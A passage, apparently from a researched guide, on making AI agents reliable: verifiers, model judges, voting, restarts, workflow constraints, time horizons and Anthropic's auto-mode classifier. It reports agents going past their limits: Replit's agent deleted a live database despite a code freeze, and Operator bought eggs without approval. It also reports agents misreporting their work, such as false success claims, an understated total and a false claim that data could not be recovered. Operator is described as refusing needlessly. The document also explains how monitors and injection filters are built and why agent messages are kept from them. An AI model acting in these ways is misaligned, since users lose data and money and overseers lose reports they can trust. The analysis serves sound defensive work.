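Those tests miss many errors. For *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote additional tests for every patch that had passed and, for 26.8% of the patches, found an input on which the agent's patch failed and the developers' patch succeeded. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes a method of strengthening the tests that includes writing plausible but incorrect patches and adding tests that reject them. Its stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed (19.8%), according to *Patch correctness in automated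 program repair* (2026). *UTBoost* (2025) found a lower rate, 15.7%, even though it counted only patches for 26 tasks whose tests it had already shown to be inadequate.

These audits may exaggerate the problem, because they treat the developers' patch as the standard. Two patches can behave differently on an unusual input and both be acceptable. Before reporting its main results, the SWE-ABS team inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the developers' patch, and revised or removed them. Such tests would have rejected good work every time, and retries would have helped only if the agent happened to guess the expected behaviour.

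The audit percentages give the share of accepted patches that are wrong, which is one minus the result of the formula above. They are easy to confuse with *f*, the share of wrong patches that are accepted. Suppose 70% of an agent's patches pass, 26.8% of those are wrong, and every rejected patch is wrong. Then 18.8% of all patches are wrong and accepted, 30% are wrong and rejected, and *f* is 18.8/48.8, or 38%.

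Few businesses have a ready-made test for each request, so a builder might ask a model to write one. *Veritas* (2026) tests this approach on 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench, in which agents work through a computer's command line. The Veritas system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions, but it rejected 97% of attempts in which the agent had done nothing and 89% of the wrong results made by cutting or corrupting a reference solution.

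### Checking the database

τ-bench compares the final database with a correct one, which a real shop doesn't have in advance. The shop can still check conditions that every correct refund must meet. The amount must not exceed what the customer paid, the order must qualify, no earlier refund may exist for the item, and the message to the customer must match the record.

Checking even the last of these conditions would catch many errors. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 9,876 runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In the domains where only the agent operates the tools, the agent claimed success in 45–48% of failures although the database showed otherwise. In the telecom domain the share was 3%, so the value of this check depends on the kind of work.

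*AgentProofBench* (2026) compares two ways of checking a web task from the states before and after it. One uses programs that a model wrote in advance, and the other uses a model as a judge. The programs accepted 3.5% of failed results, and the judge accepted 31.7%. The programs also accepted fewer successful results, 77.8% against the judge's 98.6%. If their errors were independent, requiring both to accept would let through about 1.1% of failed results and 77% of successful ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that adding a judge in this way can never increase wrong acceptances, however bad the judge is, though it can increase wrong rejections.

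A check can pass because there is nothing to examine. For example, a check that no refund exceeds the purchase price passes when the agent pays no refund. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 checks with this kind of flaw, all of which had passed review, in their own published software. After they repaired the checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged results was wrongly accepted. When they tested the same checks on 60 results damaged in a new way, 14 were accepted. A builder who estimates *f* from errors that the verifier was written to catch will therefore get a figure much too low.

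### Language models as judges

Some requirements, such as whether the agent understood what the customer wanted, are hard to write as rules. A builder can instead use a separate model call to judge from the conversation whether the agent met them. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested this on τ²-bench with six models, using the same model as agent and judge. The judge read at most the last eight messages, shortened to 300 characters each, and could not see the database.

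On the shop tasks, the judge rejected 83 of 137 wrong runs and 16 of 92 correct ones. Correct runs made up 40% of all runs and 58% of those the judge accepted. The judge added less than one cent to the cost of a run. On the airline tasks, it rejected a similar share of wrong runs, 25 of 41, but also 7 of 17 correct ones. Zhang and colleagues did not retry the rejected runs. If every shop task had the same 40% success rate, allowing up to three attempts with this judge would complete 54% of tasks correctly and 38% wrongly, compared with 33% and 24% for one attempt with the judge.

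Model verifiers caught fewer errors in *TeamBench* (2026), where one role in a team of agents is to verify the others' work. The verifying agents accepted 49.4% of failed runs and rejected only 6.6% of good ones. Wrong acceptances ranged from 36% to 77% across model providers. The choice of model also mattered in *trajectory-judge* (2026), where a judge that examined runs step by step flagged no clean runs when it used a 14-billion-parameter model, but flagged all of them when it used an 8-billion-parameter one.

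The next table puts these measurements into the formula for an agent that is right 60% of the time.

| Verifier | Correct results accepted | Wrong results accepted | Accepted results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs comparing states (*AgentProofBench*) | 77.8% | 3.5% | 97% |
| Model judge, same states (*AgentProofBench*) | 98.6% | 31.7% | 82% |
| Model judge, shop (Zhang and colleagues) | 83% | 39% | 76% |
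| Model judge, airline (Zhang and colleagues) | 59% | 39% | 69% |
| Verifying agents (*TeamBench*) | 93% | 49% | 74% |
| Generated tests (*Veritas*) | 45% | 11% | 86% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The Veritas figure for wrong results comes from damaged solutions, which may be easier to spot than an agent's real mistakes. Still, *f* affects what customers receive more than *t* does, because a verifier that accepts half of all bad work passes the errors on, while rejecting half of all good work leads to extra runs and escalations.

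A shop can measure *t* and *f* by having employees label a sample of results. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues for using a judge's measured miss rate to correct the quality figures it produces. If a verifier accepts a share *a* of first attempts, the agent's true success rate is (*a* − *f*)/(*t* − *f*). In the example above, the verifier accepts 61%, and (0.61 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10) gives the correct 60%.

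### Voting across runs

Voting needs no separate verifier. The shop could run the refund agent three times on copies of its data and choose the most common result, so two refunds of $84 would outvote one of $48. If each run has an independent 60% chance of being right and the wrong runs agree with each other, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time and a majority of nine 73.3%. Voting works better if the wrong answers differ. If the agent is right only 40% of the time, the figures under the same assumptions are 35.2% and 26.7%, so adding voters makes the outcome worse. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) shows this problem in mathematics, where a model solved many problems in some of 10,000 samples but too rarely for the correct answer to win the vote.

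Voting also cannot correct an error that every run makes. Using different models does not reliably solve this, because they often make the same mistakes. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the average of *N* votes as *p*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)/*N*, where *ρ* is the correlation between voters. With a correlation of 0.3, ten voters carry as much information as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of voters can carry as much as four. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses correlations measured between openly available models from different developers to estimate how often a vote would be wrong. If each voter is wrong 20% of the time, a vote among an unlimited number of them would still be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time.

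When an agent's output is a long document or a changed database, repeated runs rarely produce identical results, so a model has to compare them and pick one. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports that every selection method tested scored below pass@k, the chance that at least one run is correct, even when GPT-5 chose.

### Tasks that always succeed, always fail or vary

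The value of retries depends on how many tasks the agent solves in some runs but not others. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) counted these tasks in Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and technical tasks in 32 applications, such as Gmail and Kubernetes. Tasks take about 20 rounds of tool calls on average. The data cover 22 models with up to three runs per task, and all three runs are available for 2,286 combinations of model and task.

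| Outcome of three runs | Combinations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 286 | 12.5% |
| One or two successes | 515 | 22.5% |
| No success | 1,485 | 65.0% |

An agent can handle the first group of tasks with light checking, and retries with a verifier can lead to success on many tasks in the second. The builder should keep the third group away from the agent, because the verifier from the earlier example would accept a wrong result within three attempts on 27.1% of those tasks. These wrong acceptances would make up 17.6% of all combinations, while correct results could make up at most 35%.

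Three runs are too few to classify individual tasks with confidence. A task with a 20% success rate fails all three runs about half the time. The true share of mixed tasks is therefore higher than 22.5%, and some tasks that failed every run would eventually succeed if retried.

Stronger models have more tasks in the first group. Claude 4.5 Opus, the best of the 22 models, solved 57.4% of tasks at least once and 30.6% every time, so it sometimes failed just under half of the tasks it could solve. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 7.6% at least once and none every time. Newer models have since replaced both.

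### Does drifting from the usual tools cause failure?

Lee also asked what distinguishes the successful runs of a mixed task from the failed ones. For each task, he defined the usual tools as those that appeared in more than half of the successful runs by other developers' models. He scored a run by dividing the number of usual tools it used by the number of distinct tools that were either usual or used in the run. For example, if the usual tools for a refund task are the lookup, the eligibility check and the refund tool, a run that uses the lookup, the refund tool and store credit scores 0.5, because it uses two usual tools and there are four distinct tools in total.

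Successful runs scored 0.06 higher on average than failed runs of the same model on the same task. The gap was indistinguishable from zero halfway through the runs and became significant only at the three-quarter mark. A tool call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be unusual if it followed an unusual call than if it followed a usual one, compared with a baseline rate of 18.1%. Lee concludes that agents fail by drifting gradually away from the standard solution, with each unusual call making the next more likely.

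His comparison uses the same model and task in the good and bad runs, so neither a weak model nor a hard task can account for the difference. The gap also remained when he adjusted for run length and left out tools specific to the task's subject.

It is less clear that the drift causes the failure. An agent that misreads a file may get stuck and then try other tools, in which case the misreading causes both the drift and the failure. Lee acknowledges that he can't rule out such a hidden cause. His measure also partly depends on whether the run finished. In one task, the three usual tools fetch data, write a file and declare the work complete. A run that never writes the file is missing a usual tool whatever went wrong, which could help explain why the gap appears so late. Lee's example from this task doesn't look gradual either. The failed run matched the successful one for five steps, then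 fetched a web page instead of writing the file, and went on to make 32 more unusual calls. Even the 22.7 points may partly reflect ordinary work, since an agent that opens a browser usually makes several browser calls in a row.

From these data, Lee estimates what a monitor could achieve by restarting the third of runs with the lowest scores at the three-quarter mark. Their success rate would rise from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points. He calculated this gain from a statistical model and did not test it experimentally. The calculation assumes that a restarted run would keep to the usual tools as closely as successful runs of the same task do. Runs of mixed tasks succeeded 49.4% of the time on average, so a restart that did no better than an ordinary run would gain roughly half as much. The estimate also covers only mixed tasks, which a monitor couldn't identify in advance. Lee proposes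 a direct test that would split each run into two copies at the three-quarter mark, leave one alone and steer the other towards the usual tools.

### Restarting a run before it ends

A restart saves the cost of finishing a bad run, but it also throws away some good ones. Let *c* be the share of failing runs that a monitor stops, *a* the share of succeeding runs that it stops by mistake, and *r* the success rate of a restarted run. The change in the overall success rate is

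*r*((1 − *p*)*c* + *pa*) − *pa*.

With *p* and *r* both 0.6, a monitor that stops half of the failing runs and a tenth of the succeeding ones raises the success rate by 9.6 percentage points. A rule that restarts every run at the same step has *c* = *a* = 1, so it changes the success rate by *r* − *p*, which is negative if the restarted run has less time left than the original had.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), researchers took 30 failed runs, found the point in each where restarting looked better than continuing, and made eight fresh runs with the remaining budget. The fresh runs succeeded 39% of the time, against 26% for continuing. In a separate calculation from the same data, restarting at step 10 regardless of progress lowered the success rate by 7 points. The researchers chose the restart points by measuring many continuations of each run, which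 isn't practical for a live monitor, so teams using agents should expect a gain smaller than 13 points.

A monitor that predicts failure well across many tasks may only have learned which tasks are hard. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent link between long runs and failure changed substantially once researchers compared runs of the same task. Restarting doesn't help when the agent can't do the task, so a builder should test a monitor on tasks the agent sometimes completes and sometimes fails. The builder should set the monitor's threshold by the share of would-be successful runs it stops, as *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) does for coding agents. That system also passes useful partial work to the new run, and checkpoints within a run serve a similar purpose.

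### Why a second attempt needs a clean start

All of these calculations assume that a rejected attempt has no lasting effects. Zhang and colleagues' judge acts after the agent has finished, when the refund may already be in the customer's account, and rejecting the run doesn't bring the money back. The next attempt would also face a different task, because the order would already have a refund on it, and an agent that fails to notice could issue a second one.

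Duplicates can arise even within a single attempt. If the payment service completes a refund but its reply gets lost, the agent sees an error and may repeat the call. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports a test in which an agent had to activate a customer's account despite faults of this kind. Plain retries duplicated the action in 20%, 44% and 72% of runs as the faults grew more severe. When the software first checked whether the action had already happened, the rates fell to 0%, 16% and 20%.

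The safest arrangement is a sandbox, a separate copy of the data and tools where the agent's actions have no outside effects. The refund agent can try there as often as necessary, and the shop's software makes one real payment after the verifier accepts. Jarmak recommends recording each outside action under an identifying number before attempting it. If the software crashes, its replacement reuses the number, and a payment service that recognises the number returns the earlier result instead of paying twice. Where a sandbox is impractical, the builder can allow retries for reversible actions, such as issuing store credit that can be cancelled until it is spent, and escalate after one failed attempt at anything else.

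A restart can't undo the conversation with the customer either. If the agent has promised the customer $84, the customer will remember it. The shop can reduce this problem by having the agent collect the facts in one conversation, then rerun only the decision step from the written record before telling the customer the result.

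## Limiting what the agent may do and for how long

A workflow constraint makes some errors impossible, so a verifier doesn't have to find them afterward. For example, if the payment tool accepts each order number only once, the refund agent can't refund an order twice. Two incidents from 2025 show that a limit written into the agent's instructions gives no such guarantee.

### Instructions that agents did not follow

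In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. After nine days he told the agent to freeze the code, and he returned to find that it had erased his database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) describes screenshots in which the agent admitted ignoring an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

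Lemkin's own posts support the main facts. On July 18 he wrote that the agent had deleted the entire database "during a code freeze and shutdown" (quoted in The Stack). In another post that day, reproduced in Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company's Live Database*, he complained that Replit had been "constantly ignoring code freezes". The instruction had therefore failed before. The agent evidently still had permission to delete live data, so the freeze was only a written instruction.

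The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that restores the database along with the code, and *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that Replit did recover the data. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is no more trustworthy, because the model generated it after the deletion and it is not a record of the cause. The agent could not have deleted the live database without credentials for it. Geeks Around Globe lists separating databases among Replit's later fixes.

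Operator, an OpenAI agent that controlled a web browser, ignored a similar limit with much less at stake. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025), Geoffrey Fowler describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He logged it in to grocery services that stored his credit cards so that it could search. While he was away from his computer, Operator bought a dozen eggs without asking for his approval. It paid $13.19 for the eggs and $18.24 in delivery charges, fees and a tip, but reported the total as $19.68 instead of $31.43.

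OpenAI had trained the model to ask for confirmation before purchases and other consequential actions. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports that in a test of 607 tasks, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. If purchases are typical of those tasks, about 80 in every thousand would go through without confirmation. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that the company was examining why it "occasionally doesn't send confirmations".

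Such training is still useful. When OpenAI gave 100 everyday prompts to a version without safeguards, it found 13 errors, five of them severe or hard to reverse, and it estimates that confirmations cut this risk by about 90%. Other limits in Operator worked whether or not the model followed its training. The software blocked some websites, and on sensitive ones, such as email services, it paused the run whenever the user became inactive or left the page. If OpenAI had applied the pause rule to grocery sites, the run would have stopped when Fowler walked away. A grocery account with no saved card would also have prevented the purchase.

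### Constraints from the strictest to the loosest

Constraints differ in how much they leave to the agent, and a builder can combine several of them.

The strictest limit is a fixed sequence, in which ordinary software chooses each step and the model works only within it. For a refund, the software would always look up the order, check eligibility, pay and send a message, while the model would extract the order number from the customer's email and write the reply. The model couldn't skip a check or pay before the eligibility test. It could still extract the wrong order number, and Yagubyan found that the arguments passed to tools vary more between runs than the choice of tools does. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an insurance system that always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and searches for risks, in that order, with an agent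 working on its own within each stage.

A less rigid design gives each run a state, such as "order found", "eligible" or "refunded", and lists the moves allowed from each one. The agent may ask questions or repeat a lookup as needed, but the refund tool works only in the "eligible" state, and a run can't return to that state from "refunded". This prevents a refund without an eligibility check and a second refund on the same order. The agent can still choose badly among the permitted moves, for example by granting store credit to a customer who wants her money back, or go back and forth between two states. The software must also set the state from the tool's result, because otherwise the agent could mark an order eligible without checking it.

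Restricting an agent's tools and credentials limits what it can reach but lets it choose the order of its work. One team that Pan and colleagues interviewed gives its agents read-only access to live systems, so they can report a fault to an engineer but can't change anything. Another gives the agent the same permissions as the person using it. The database enforces such permissions itself, so they hold even if the agent writes its own commands. Removing a tool from the agent's list is less effective if the agent also has a browser or a command line, because it may use those to reach the same service. The agent can still misuse the permissions it needs. An agent that has to pay refunds can pay the wrong one, and a read-only agent can still reveal private data.

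Software can also validate the arguments of each call. A refund tool might require that the order belong to the customer in the conversation, or reject any amount above the purchase price. Removing an argument is often better. If the tool takes only an order number and reads the amount from the shop's records, the agent can no longer refund $48 instead of $84. The agent can still pass an argument that is valid but wrong, such as another order by the same customer. One of the five serious errors in OpenAI's test was a medication reminder set for the wrong date, which any check of the date's format would have accepted.

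Spending and step limits don't prevent errors, but they limit how much errors cost. Even with a limit of $100 per refund, an agent that handles 1,000 refunds a week could lose $100,000 a week, so the shop also needs a daily or weekly total. A step limit stops endless loops and caps the cost of a run. It also cuts off some runs that would have succeeded, and it can leave work half done if the agent has already made changes.

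Another arrangement lets the agent propose changes but not make them. For example, the agent writes a proposed refund to a table of drafts, and a separate program, which alone holds the payment credentials, decides whether to pay it. If the agent's run stops halfway, it leaves only an unused draft. But if the program pays every draft that has the right format, wrong refunds will still go out, so a verifier of the kind described in the previous section, or a person, needs to check the drafts first. At one company in Pan and colleagues' study, agents recommend repairs to live systems and engineers carry them out.

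A sandbox, a separate copy of data and tools, gives the agent the most freedom, but it is safe only if it has no working connection to the real payment service. The finished work can still contain errors, which take effect once someone applies it outside the sandbox. Only one of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues studied lets its agent explore without a set workflow. That team uses a sandbox and runs automatic tests before anything reaches the live system.

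### Run length and checkpoints

Suppose each step of a run succeeds 99% of the time, the steps are independent, and a single failed step ruins the result. A 10-step run then succeeds 90.4% of the time (0.99¹⁰), and a 50-step run succeeds 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Shortening runs is therefore one of the simplest ways to make an agent more reliable, if the work allows it.

If the work does need 50 steps, a builder can add checkpoints, points at which the software inspects the work so far and from which the agent can redo it. Say there is one after every 10 steps, including the last. A checkpoint that finds an error sends the agent back to the previous one for a single fresh attempt, and it escalates the task if that attempt also fails. Let *q* be the chance that a 10-step segment succeeds and *d* the checkpoint's catch rate. The segment ends correctly with probability

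*q* + (1 − *q*)*dq*.

With *q* = 0.904 and perfect detection, each segment ends correctly 99.1% of the time, and all five do so 95.5% of the time. The next table shows what happens when the checkpoints miss some errors.

| Catch rate at each checkpoint | Correct | Escalated | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 2.9% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 76.4% | 1.1% | 22.4% |
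| 0% | 60.5% | 0% | 39.5% |

Checkpoints that miss half of all errors still raise the success rate by 16 points. But a builder who expects perfect detection will expect no wrong results to reach customers, when at a catch rate of 80% customers get one nearly one time in ten.

False alarms also add up. If detectors that catch every error also reject 5% of good segments, the share of correct runs falls from 95.5% to 90.5%, because some good work fails inspection twice and goes to an employee. Doubling the checkpoints to one every five steps would raise the share of correct runs from 95.5% to 97.6% without false alarms, but only from 90.5% to 91.1% with them.

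A single test at the end of the run, with one complete retry, does less well than checkpoints. With perfect detection, it gives 84.4% correct results and takes about 70 steps on average. Checkpoints take about 55 because the agent repeats 10 steps after an error instead of 50.

These figures all assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That holds for agent B from the first section, which can fail any task, but not for agent A, which always fails the same ones. If every failing segment would fail again, perfect checkpoints leave the success rate at 60.5% and send the other 39.5% of tasks to employees. The checkpoints still prevent wrong results, but they save no labour on the failed tasks. The calculation also assumes that the agent can undo everything since the last checkpoint, so a payment or an email to a customer should wait until the work has passed a checkpoint.

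The arithmetic may be too pessimistic in two other respects. Agents sometimes notice a mistake and correct it a few steps later, and some steps, such as an unnecessary lookup, can go wrong without affecting the result. A builder should therefore estimate *q* by running each segment many times rather than by multiplying guessed success rates for single steps.

### Does the failure rate stay constant as tasks get longer?

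The research organisation METR measures how AI agents' success rate falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software, and has agents attempt the same ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the human working time at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which the curve predicts 80% success. Both horizons measure how long tasks take a person, and an agent that succeeds is typically several times faster.

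Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for these curves. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, however far it has already come. The probability of success then halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, and doubling a task's length squares the probability. If *T* is the 50% horizon, the agent succeeds on a task of length *t* with probability 0.5^(*t*/*T*). The 80% horizon is therefore (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5) × *T*, or about 0.322*T*. The 50-step calculation uses the same model but measures length in steps. At 99% per step, the agent has a 50% horizon of about 69 steps and an 80% horizon of about 22.

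METR's measurements give a shorter 80% horizon than this model predicts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ord's prediction for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 19 minutes |
| o3 | about 110 minutes | about 30 minutes | 35 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | about 39 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | below 72 minutes | 93 minutes |

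Ord took both figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet from METR. The 50% horizon for o3 comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from METR's announcement, quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. The last three 80% horizons follow from the steepness of the success curves that Zhao (2026) fitted to METR's published runs in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. In METR's later, larger set of tasks, the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon for nine of the ten models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, because their success curves are so shallow. Newer models have longer horizons, but METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

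For any one model, the gap between a quarter and a third could be measurement error. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 runs from under two hours to more than 20. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that most reasonable changes to the analysis lower the recent 50% horizons and many raise the 80% horizons, which would bring the ratio closer to Ord's prediction. A few odd failures on very short tasks can also lower an 80% horizon. One reader discussing Claude Opus 4.5 points out that it succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks that take humans two to four hours but about half of those that take four to 16, so the time a task takes a human is only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent.

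Still, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is below a third for nearly all of the models. Hamilton (2026) fitted a curve in which the failure rate may rise or fall with time, and found that it falls, with a shape parameter between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models, where 1 would mean a constant rate. On such a curve the 80% horizon is between 15% and 28% of the 50% horizon, which fits some of the measured ratios better than a third does. Ord changed his mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he accepts that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate.

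Zhao shows that the curves can't establish that title's suggestion that an agent which has survived the first hour of a task is safer in the second, because they compare different tasks and never follow one task through. If the suggestion were true, a builder could put most checkpoints near the start. For example, if an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 10 hours on the other half, it succeeds on 74% of 10-minute tasks, 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to fall steeply with length, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

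Repeated runs can help to separate the two explanations. If an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, it is exactly as likely to succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task, even when some tasks are harder than others. In METR's data, the median frontier model was as likely to succeed twice in a row on one task as once on a task only about 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. Under Zhao's assumptions, this suggests that the failure rate rises during a task, as it would if early errors made later ones more likely. But the result disappears in the newer data when Zhao uses only tasks that people were actually timed on, and it may just mean that difficulty grows faster than human working time. Zhao concludes that settling the question requires testing the same task at several lengths.

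A builder therefore can't use a published time horizon to decide which steps are most dangerous, and has to look at where the agent's runs go wrong. The horizon is also a poor guide to whether retries will help. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third and has mixed outcomes on the rest.

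The 80% horizon is more useful as a warning against giving an agent work near its 50% horizon. A team that needs 99% success would have to assign much shorter tasks. Ord's original model puts the 99% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about four minutes, and it would be even shorter if the agent's failure rate falls as a task goes on. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, mostly very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Splitting a job helps if the pieces are independent. METR treats 1,000 unrelated one-hour problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because an agent can fail one without affecting the others.

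### How long companies let agents run

Companies that used agents in 2025 mostly kept runs short. Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom described a system in regular use or in a pilot with real users. Of these deployed systems, 68% ran for at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47% for fewer than five. (The "at most 10" comes from the paper's abstract; the main text says fewer than 10.) Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used workflows with steps that the builders had defined in advance. The teams said they limited the number of steps because the problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs caused delays.

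The 68% is based on 60 answers because every question was optional, and chance alone gives it a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Selection bias may matter more, because the researchers found respondents through a conference, a meetup, an online course and their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They also looked for successful deployments. Without a comparison group of failed projects, the study can't show that short runs made these systems succeed. Teams with simple tasks may have needed only a few steps anyway.

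The survey ran from late July to late October 2025, and the interviews began in April. Interviewed teams that named their models used ones such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, which newer models have since overtaken. Companies may now allow longer runs, but even with better models, a limit is still useful because a person can review five steps more easily than 50.

### What constraints cost

A constraint also applies to cases its builder did not foresee. τ-bench allows only one return or exchange per order, so even a perfect agent can give Mei Davis, a customer who wants both, only the return. An employee with the authority to make an exception could do both. The same rule can make a small mistake permanent, as when GPT-4o exchanged one item too early and could not make another exchange on that order.

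OpenAI measured a similar loss in Operator, which it had deliberately trained to be cautious. On a standard test of acceptable and forbidden requests, Operator avoided unnecessary refusals 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o. Blocking a tool in software has the same effect on a legitimate request as a refusal by the model. Fowler also considered Operator's constant pauses for passwords and other information one of its biggest limitations, though they kept his passwords out of its records.

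Workflows also need maintenance. Pan and colleagues report that prompts and surrounding software become tied to a particular model's behavior, so switching to a newer model can break them. One team therefore had to keep older models running alongside their replacements.

A shop can measure the cost of lost flexibility by sending every request that doesn't fit the workflow to an employee and counting them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 weekly refund requests don't fit, and each takes $5 of an employee's time. The constraint then costs $250 a week, which is less than the shop would save by preventing three wrong $84 refunds a week. If the same kind of exception recurs, the builder can add a path for it and test it before the agent uses it.

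## Rules and classifiers that block single actions

Some actions are right in one run and wrong in the next, so a builder can't forbid them outright. The refund agent should pay $84 for a broken blender but not for one that is still in transit. A guardrail has to check each call as the agent makes it. If a simple rule can separate the good calls from the bad ones, the builder should use it, because it takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. A classifier is useful when whether a call is right depends on what someone asked for.

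Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a well-documented guardrail of this kind. The agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. At the start of 2026, it asked for approval before doing either by default. Users approved 93% of these requests, and some turned them off. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a classifier approves or refuses the actions instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents that led to it. In one, the agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and in another it tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic calls such actions overeager, because the agent was trying to help but did more than the user wanted.

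### One command, from proposal to refusal

In another incident, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on the same code, and it can exist on the programmer's computer, the team's shared server, or both. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those whose names matched a pattern. In auto mode, the command would go through the following steps.

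1. The software applies any rules the user has set to forbid certain actions or always ask about them. Anthropic runs these rules before the classifier, so the classifier can't overrule them.
2. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run immediately, as do commands that the user has specifically allowed. The deletion is neither.
3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the programmer can inspect and reverse them with version control, which records changes to the code. The deletion isn't a file edit.
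4. The classifier, which at launch was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, produces a single token, yes or no. Its instructions tell it to "err on the side of blocking". A command that it doesn't flag runs at once.
5. If it flags the command, the same model reads the same text again and reasons before answering. Here the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer, so the classifier blocks it.
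6. The software returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, which can then delete only the local branches or ask which ones the user meant.

As an exception to the second step, auto mode suspends broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the classifier. For example, many users have a standing rule that allows every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run any Python program it writes.

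The classifier's instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using untrusted code or services, and bypassing review on shared systems. An organisation can change these rules, add exceptions and list the systems it trusts. By default, that list contains only the project's code repository.

### What the classifier receives

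The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes everything else the agent has written, because the agent might argue that an action is safe or that the user has already approved it. It also removes the results of tool calls, because a web page or file may contain instructions planted by an attacker (prompt injection) that the classifier might follow. A separate scanner looks for planted instructions in tool results and warns the agent about them.

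Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results, which made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The chosen arrangement omits tool results, so if the agent is about to cancel job abc123 and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a search or made it up.

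When the agent delegates part of its work to a second agent, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so the task appears fully authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the instruction before the second agent starts and that agent's whole history of actions when it finishes.

The refund agent would need a different version of this design, because a customer can't authorise their own refund the way a programmer can authorise a deletion in their own project. The guardrail should use the shop's policy to decide whether a refund is allowed, and treat the customer's message as a claim to verify. It also needs the order record to check the amount, and the software should fetch that record directly from the database so that the agent can't misquote it.

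### Anthropic's test results

Anthropic tested the two stages on three sets of actions.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees' agents | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

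The second stage examines only actions the first has flagged, so it can release them but can't catch anything the first stage missed. On the real traffic, it removed about 810 of roughly 850 false alarms. It also released some of the overeager actions that the first stage had rightly stopped.

The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in 52 cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only overeager actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterward, and those nobody noticed may be harder to catch. The 0.4% false alarm rate is more precise, with an interval of about 0.3% to 0.5%. But all 10,000 calls came from one company, and a team with different servers and procedures could see more false alarms.

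### How many blocks are correct

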